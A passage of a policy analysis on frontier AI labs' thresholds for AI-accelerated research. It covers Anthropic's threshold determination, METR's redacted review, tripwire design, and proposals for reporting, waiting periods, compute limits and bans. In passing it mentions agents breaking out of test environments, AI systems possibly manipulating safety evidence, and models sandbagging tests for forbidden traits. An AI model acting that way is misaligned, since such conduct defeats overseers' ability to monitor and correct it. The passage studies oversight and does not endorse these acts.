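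Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and its prospectus changed quickly. Zinner compared three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had designated no current model as over the threshold |
| 2 November | It had in fact missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
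| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold |

Anthropic based its 10 November determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the system card assessed a single model, while the determination was about the company's overall progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so anyone who did not read an amended share prospectus could easily have missed the determination. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4 as current.

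The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. The forecasts that METR saw remain redacted, and according to Brinsa, METR complained that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic thinks it has crossed the threshold, but they can't check why.

### Baseline, scale and attribution

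Cotra had read METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy four days before the determination and concluded that the company already seemed to be over the threshold. Anthropic at that point was still saying that it might imminently be. They were applying one definition to much the same trend, though Anthropic had also seen the redacted evidence. Small differences in method are enough to produce different verdicts:

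| What someone compares | Result | Over 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output with and without AI, on Kwa's estimate for spring 2026 | About 2.5 | Yes |
| Anthropic's index scores before and after October 2025 | 1.9 | No |
| The same, with all developers' models in the analysis | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | On the line |
| The same, against a baseline 10 per cent faster | 1.8 | No |
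| The same, counting only AI's estimated 80 per cent share | 1.7 | No |
| An 81-fold year against the 2018–2024 average | 1.2 | No |

METR's baseline is an average up to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. If the fastest stretch of three generations was 10 per cent faster than METR's average, "about 2" becomes 1.8. Anyone who thinks AI was already contributing by early 2025 would have to exclude the later months, which could raise or lower the result.

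METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private report, which means that the company made 1.97 years of ordinary progress in one year, 11 days of ordinary progress short of the two-year threshold. In the policy's own example, effective compute would have grown 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure the combined effect of a year's research to within 7 per cent, so 1.97 is in practice indistinguishable from 2.

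Attribution matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling. METR's estimate of 80 per cent easily meets that requirement. If AI alone had to double the pace, the same estimate would give a speedup of 1.7 times, below the threshold. The looser wording is better for a warning, because proving the cause would take longer than proving the acceleration.

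The words "observe or expect" also let Anthropic declare the threshold met before any measurement shows it. Without this wording, the company could have made its November finding only by claiming that current models had already met the test. But the policy sets no limit on how far ahead the company may look, so anyone who expects progress to double eventually could say that the threshold is met now. The wording would also allow someone who distrusts forecasts to wait for the data.

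### What the companies have promised to do

Anthropic separates the actions it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April, and systematic tests of its models' tendencies. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It plans for its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

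The industry recommendations are much stricter. A developer would have to argue convincingly that neither states nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that the models had no dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems might have produced much of the evidence for such an argument, and might have manipulated it. The company says it cannot commit to meeting these standards on its own.

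Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither situation looks likely soon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, and nobody has strong evidence that every leading developer could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

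The wording of Anthropic's policy also leaves it unclear whether the November determination makes any existing model "highly capable". The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research, but dramatic acceleration is a property of a trend rather than of a single model, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits important evidence. If no existing model qualifies, the company can be over its threshold without yet having to obtain that review.

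Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether to go ahead, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The trust is a body of outside trustees who help choose the board. The board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it is going ahead largely because other companies pose the same risk.

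OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper. At the High threshold, safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys the model, which for self-improvement mainly means security against theft. At the Critical threshold, safeguards must also do this during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide and may adjust the requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

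When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability levels, the company calls for stronger security and a review of the safety case before an external launch. In September 2025 it extended those reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its levels for machine-learning research. This matters because a rule that applied only at release would take effect after much of the acceleration had happened.

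### What OpenAI's pause stopped

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests what a halt might achieve. It paused some training in July and August after a security incident, not because of its self-improvement threshold. When it also restricted its Astra model in August, it assigned more chips to other models, which offset most of the resulting drop within a week.

The size of the two changes implies that the share of chips used by Astra-class models fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. OpenAI had restricted one class of model but hardly reduced the amount of research, and experiments per researcher reached a record that month.

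A two-month halt of this kind might delay the next model by much less than two months if training recipes found on other models also work on the restricted one. Researchers could then keep improving their methods on those other models and apply them as soon as the pause ends. If a recipe works only on the model where it was found, work on the restricted model is set back by the full two months.

Putting idle chips to other uses was sensible if OpenAI's aim was to keep one dangerous model contained while it improved security. But reusing the chips would defeat the purpose of a halt triggered by acceleration, because the danger would then come from the pace of research as a whole.

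### Revised thresholds, interested judges and late warnings

Critics expect companies to rewrite thresholds as they approach them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects laboratories to modify any threshold that a model has technically crossed if the model seems harmless. Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons gives this some support. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make such weapons, and since May has covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's models may meet the old standard but, according to the company, do not meet the new one.

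For AI research the record is more mixed. Anthropic dropped the entry-level test when it could barely rule out that its models met it, and in July it excluded a kind of AI-driven speed-up that some people would have counted. But the change of baseline probably made the acceleration test easier to meet, and in November the company declared that test met. Anthropic argues that nobody could have written a good definition in 2024, before anyone had seen what partial automation looked like. This is fair, but the argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic published its verdict under both the old and the new wording each time it made a change.

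The complaint that companies judge themselves dates back to at least 2024. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that year, one reader objected that the chief executive has an enormous incentive to deploy models, because holding back might endanger the company. Another replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only approve or reject a report arguing that a model has not crossed a threshold. This is correct, but those two people still decide whether the argument is good enough. The current officer is Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, whose duties include interpreting the policy when its meaning is unclear.

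METR's outside review helped by revealing how close Anthropic's private estimate was to two, which readers could not have learned from the public report. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting the review and giving METR extensive access. But METR could not demand data or decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review since April but had not done so by the August report.

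Late detection is the most serious of the three criticisms, and Anthropic concedes most of it. It told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators and that it had already missed one acceleration. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but the company declared a crossing on 10 November, 118 days later. At twice the old pace, its models would have improved as much in that time as they previously did in almost eight months. Anthropic answers that the word "expect" lets it act on a forecast. But it declared the crossing only after METR had found that the pace had probably doubled, so the forecast gave little warning in this case.

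### Designing a tripwire that works

A better threshold would be based on a quantity that two people could calculate separately and agree on. The company could fix the baseline dates, the models to include and the statistical method in advance, then publish the baseline as a number. Compute efficiency would be a good candidate because it distinguishes clearly between similar speed-ups, and a capabilities index could be used to check it.

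No single metric covers both speed and control, so a company would also need a threshold for how much research agents do with little supervision. Anthropic's policy already notes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder measures might be sensible. One could be based on the company's automation index, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A threshold of 10 per cent would have given warning well before anyone could see a change in the capability trend.

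The trigger also has to be lower than the level that the company considers dangerous, because it takes time to notice a crossing and more time to respond. If the speed-up grows by a factor *g* each year, detection takes *d* months and preparation takes *p* months, then

trigger = dangerous level ÷ *g*^((*d* + *p*)/12)

Suppose a company wants its safeguards ready by the time progress is twice as fast, and expects the speed-up to grow from 1.3 to 2 within a year, so *g* is 1.54. If detection takes three months and preparation takes six, the trigger should be a speed-up of about 1.45. Cutting detection to one month would allow a trigger of 1.55, with fewer false alarms. Having the safeguards ready in advance would allow an even higher trigger.

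Even with a margin, the measurement remains uncertain. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is well above a trigger of 1.45, but its figure of 1.4 with all developers' models is just below. The company therefore has to say beforehand whether it will act only once it has shown that the threshold was crossed, or as soon as it can't rule that out. OpenAI took the second approach in August, when it said publicly that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, without waiting to establish that its model had it. The same standard applied to research would have set off Anthropic's tripwire by July at the latest, since its private report found it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. That standard produces more false alarms, and a company that has to respond to several may start to look for ways around the rule.

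Somebody has to decide by a fixed date whether a company has crossed a threshold, and that person should not own shares whose value depends on the answer. The judge could be an outside evaluator or a board committee with its own technical staff, if it sees the unredacted evidence and the company cannot refuse its requests. If missing data keep the judge from deciding in time, the company should have to act as if it had crossed the threshold. Otherwise it would gain by withholding the data. The judge can announce the verdict and how far the company was from the threshold without releasing the evidence, so no trade secrets need to be published.

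The company would also need to write down its response before it knows when it will have to act. OpenAI's reassigned chips show how precise that response has to be. A promise to "pause development" could mean stopping one training run, stopping all reinforcement learning, or capping the compute that agents may use for research across the company. A workable version might cap all research compute except for safety work, require a person to approve any experiment above a certain size, and specify which safeguards the judge must see working before the cap is lifted.

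Anthropic objects to such promises because a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. This is a serious argument against an unconditional halt, but not against most of the design. A company loses little to its rivals by freezing its baseline, naming an independent judge or having logging and security ready early. It could also make only the step that would set it back most depend on what competitors do, if it says in advance what evidence about them would be enough.

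## What companies must disclose and what governments could require

Most of what outsiders know about AI's role in AI research comes from companies that chose to publish it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover some of the risks from models that companies use only internally, but none requires companies to report how fast their research is going. Proposals to fill that gap range from public reporting to a ban.

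### What developers publish now

In May 2026 Anthropic promised to publish more detail about how AI tools had sped up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and it published reports in June and September. OpenAI also plans to stay open about its progress towards recursive self-improvement, while protecting security and proprietary information. Neither promise includes a schedule or a fixed list of measures, so either company could stop publishing an unfavourable figure without saying so.

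| Developer | Reports on AI's part in its research | Staff surveys | Outside assessment of acceleration | Method notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June and September 2026, plus risk reports | Several, some without the question asked | METR, with most of the key evidence redacted | Fuller for its automation index than for its surveys |
| OpenAI | September and November 2026 | One question on trading headcount for agents, plus interviews | None known | Appendix to the September report |
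| Google | None known, but papers on single systems such as AlphaEvolve | None known | None known | In those papers |
| Meta | None known, but a paper on agents that write kernels | None known | None known | In that paper |
| xAI | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | None known, but some data on research spending | None known | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | None known, but technical reports on finished models | None known | None known | None known |

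"None known" is a weaker claim than "none", especially for Chinese developers, who may publish details that few people outside China have noticed. According to Chan and colleagues, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that AI generates half of Google's new code. This figure has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's 80 per cent.

Of the two companies that publish most, OpenAI explains its measures better, and it notes that its usage figures miss some of the tools its researchers use. Anthropic is the only one to have let outsiders examine its internal data on acceleration. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June report doesn't separate the gains due to AI from those due to more compute, more data and human-led research. A reader could therefore learn a lot about how much Anthropic's staff use Claude, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

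### Which rules reach models used only inside a company

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

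SB 53 therefore covers the risk from using unreleased models, but not the speed of research. It defines a catastrophe by the harm a single incident causes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to tell the state only if it had treated the acceleration as a source of such harm.

SB 53 could still affect acceleration indirectly. If a company's published framework includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, failing to do what the framework requires can break the law, and the company can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

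New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely, so both laws cover catastrophic risk from internal use but not the pace of research.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider as possible sources of risk. It therefore addresses the subject more directly than either American law. But developers only have to consider what that ability could lead to, not report how much it has sped up research. The Act's duties also depend on a company placing a model on the European market, so a model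 that a company uses only to build other models, and never sells, may fall outside them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

The newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

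The accord is voluntary, and neither deadline concerns the pace of research. It could still help, because an auditor who already has access to a company's records could later check its figures on acceleration. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord also advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with roughly an employee's access.

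### Public tracking of self-improvement

OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is more cautious. Companies would publish reports on how they track that progress, redacted for security and trade secrets. They would give their measurements to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically.

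OpenAI leaves the choice of measures to CAISI, which would develop them with companies and academics. Obvious candidates would be agents' success on real tasks, how researchers use their time, and gains in compute efficiency.

The argument for tracking is that governments can't respond to what they can't see. OpenAI also argues that a lack of shared measurements could intensify competition, presumably because companies that don't know how fast their rivals are moving will assume the worst. But accurate figures could also intensify competition. If one company reported that its progress had doubled, its competitors might spend more on agents to catch up. A bad measure written into law would also be hard to remove.

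A company could evade the duty without falsifying anything by changing how its classifier defines success, moving routine engineering out of its research organisation, or giving agents the tasks that make the figures look best. Requiring it to recalculate old figures whenever it changes a definition would prevent much of this. Permission to redact trade secrets is a larger loophole, because Anthropic could have used it to justify most of the redactions in METR's assessment.

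OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the plan's obligations must be carried out in order, and that the plan doesn't state their prerequisites. CAISI would need money, expert staff and secure computers before it could measure anything. If Congress overrode the state laws immediately, companies could spend years under weaker rules than they have now.

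The two companies disagreed most about who should have the power to stop a model. In OpenAI's June plan, CAISI evaluates the most capable models before public release and recommends safeguards, but can't block their release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the company may release the model. AI policy commentator Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks civilian and mostly unclassified testing is the way to keep evaluation from turning into a licensing system. Anthropic's Amodei wants the government to be able to block both public releases and internal training or use, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

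OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Kahn reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce safety frameworks like OpenAI's.

### Confidential reports in aggregate

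Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect sensitive measurements in confidence and possibly combine them into industry-wide figures. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by agents to undermine research, how compute is divided among its uses, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Companies could report more candidly than they would in public, and officials would see the trend without revealing any one company's methods.

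However, an average can hide the company that matters most. If one of five companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average speed-up is only 1.2 times. The government could also publish the highest figure without naming the company, but in an industry this small people would probably guess which one it was.

Publishing an average also does little to protect companies' secrets when few of them report. If only two do, each can use the average and its own figure to work out the other's exactly. With five, each can work out only the total for the other four. A government would do better to keep each company's figures and publish only the industry average, so that officials can still see which company is pulling ahead.

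Confidential figures need as much checking as public ones. Government technical staff or certified auditors could compare a company's reports with its accounts, computing logs and incident records. If the government didn't check, no outsider could catch a company that mislabelled its agents' compute or decisions. An agency that depends on companies' cooperation might prefer not to check.

### Waiting periods

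Amodei's proposed law includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. No one could use a new model with much greater capabilities to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. Amodei proposes a period of 60 to 90 days for the law, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

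Such a wait would not slow research by its full length, because researchers could go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research output *g* times as high, then

research time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/*g*)

With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, *g* is the square root of the extra labour uplift from the new model:

| Extra labour uplift from the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
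|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 2 times | 4 days | 26 days |
| 10 times | 10 days | 62 days |

At present, a 14-day wait would therefore hardly slow Anthropic down. Its main benefit would be time to test a model before the model can change the code that trains its successor. A wait between generations would matter far more if acceleration became runaway. If AI systems could build a new generation in a month, for example, a 90-day pause would lengthen each cycle from one month to four.

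An embedded evaluator could check the limit by reading the logs of which models staff use and for what. Deciding what "significantly greater capabilities" means is harder. A company could release ten small updates internally, each too small to trigger the wait. It could say it was using a new model only for products, although product and research teams share much of their code. It could also use the model to write training data. A rule based on the total gain since the last wait would prevent the first workaround but not the other two.

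Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay may slow the company more than its 14-day rule, though researchers can use the time to improve the training recipe. Amodei argues that voluntary action is not enough, because one careless company could put the public at risk.

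### Limits on research compute

A government could instead limit the computing power a company uses for research. Computing power is easier to measure than good ideas, and inspectors could compare a company's records with its electricity use, chip purchases and cloud bills. Amodei wants the law to moderate the pace of AI across the industry, which would not necessarily require a compute limit.

The size of the cut needed depends on how much a shortage of compute holds back research, which is disputed. Suppose agents have made better methods arrive three times as fast, which would double overall progress. Under the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, the government would have to cut experiment compute to a ninth to bring research output back to its old level. If labour and compute replace each other less easily, with an elasticity of 0.7, cutting it to a little over a quarter would be enough.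 Compute limits therefore work best if the sceptics of runaway progress are right about bottlenecks, but in that case the limits are also least necessary.

OpenAI's experience in August shows why a limit would have to cover the whole company. OpenAI restricted Astra, but extra chips for other models largely offset the restriction, and the company concluded that restricted compute will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The easiest way around a limit on research compute would be to label research as something else. A test of a new training method can look like work on a product, and reinforcement learning that makes a model more obedient can also make it more capable. If the rule exempted safety work, someone would have to check what companies called safety work. Companies could also rent chips abroad, or make their experiments smaller and more informative, which data centre inspectors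 could not prevent.

The main objection is that limits at home could let Chinese developers catch up. To prevent this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter chip export controls, blocks on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of model weights and algorithmic secrets. Limits would also slow useful research, including some that makes AI safer.

### Subpoenas

Congress could act without passing a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should see METR's full report. The evidence already exists, so a subpoena would not require a new measure. Committee staff could ask METR's researchers whether the documents were complete, and company officials could testify under oath.

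Requests without legal force have had limited success. On 27 November a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic replied on 4 December that it could not provide the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In the United States, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about agents that had broken out of test environments, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas.

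A subpoena captures a company's documents at only one point in time, and months of negotiation could make them out of date. The company could also interpret the request narrowly or keep sensitive conclusions out of writing. A committee with little experience of protecting technical secrets could leak them. A subpoena aimed only at Anthropic would punish the one company that let outsiders measure its acceleration, which could discourage other companies from inviting METR. Congress could reduce that problem by sending the same questions to every leading developer and letting technical experts read the answers in a secure room.

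### Proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

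The argument for a ban is that no amount of reporting will stop a dangerous system. If companies can't show they would keep control of AI systems that do all the research, people shouldn't have to wait for proof of disaster before stopping the work. OpenAI itself says nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. A ban would also remove the pressure on companies to keep up with each other, at least where the law applies.

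A ban on superintelligence would require regulators to measure capabilities, and a ban on self-improvement would require them to measure how much of the research people still do, both of which are difficult. Banning any AI that helps build a better one would cover coding agents that thousands of researchers already use. If the ban covered only research without any human involvement, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each step. A workable law would need something in between, such as a minimum amount of human review for each major training decision, and inspectors who could tell real review from a formality. A company might still train its models to do badly on tests for the forbidden traits, or move the work to another country.

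Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a pause would be hard to enforce abroad. The bill also faces a more immediate obstacle, since Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

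### Checking a claim without helping competitors

All of the reporting proposals face the same conflict. To check whether a company's research has really accelerated, outsiders need to know how much its methods have improved and why, but those details could also show competitors which methods to copy and so speed up the whole industry. Anthropic gave this as its reason for the redactions, and it is a serious one for anybody who wants AI development to slow down. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since White's letter describes the same information as highly commercially sensitive.

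A company can avoid much of the conflict by disclosing its results but not its methods. If it reports that it now needs a tenth of the compute to match last year's model, competitors learn that a large improvement is possible but not how to make it. Knowing that it is possible gives them more reason to look for a way to do it, but they can already infer much of this from the company's new models.

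Auditors with full access could check a company's methods and publish only their verdict. They would need the right to choose which data to examine, question staff in private and run tests on unreleased models. The company could redact technical details but not the verdict or how uncertain it is. METR has already negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. A law could give every auditor at least that right.

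Audits replace trust in the company with trust in the auditor, who may want to be hired again. AB 1405, a California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September, would set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. The government could also choose the auditor and collect the fee from companies, so that the auditor wouldn't lose business by reporting an unwelcome finding. When a finding would trigger strict rules, two teams could examine the same evidence separately.

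Delayed publication would let the public check the auditors too. The delay should be longer than the gap between the company and the rivals it worries about. If those rivals are about six months behind, details released after three months could still help them, but after twelve months they will probably have found the same methods or better ones. Some secrets stay useful to rivals for longer, so the auditor could extend the delay for a specific item rather than a whole chapter.

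A year is too long to wait for a warning, so the company would have to publish the verdict and the main numbers immediately, and the supporting evidence later. Companies and auditors would then announce figures knowing that outsiders could eventually recalculate them.
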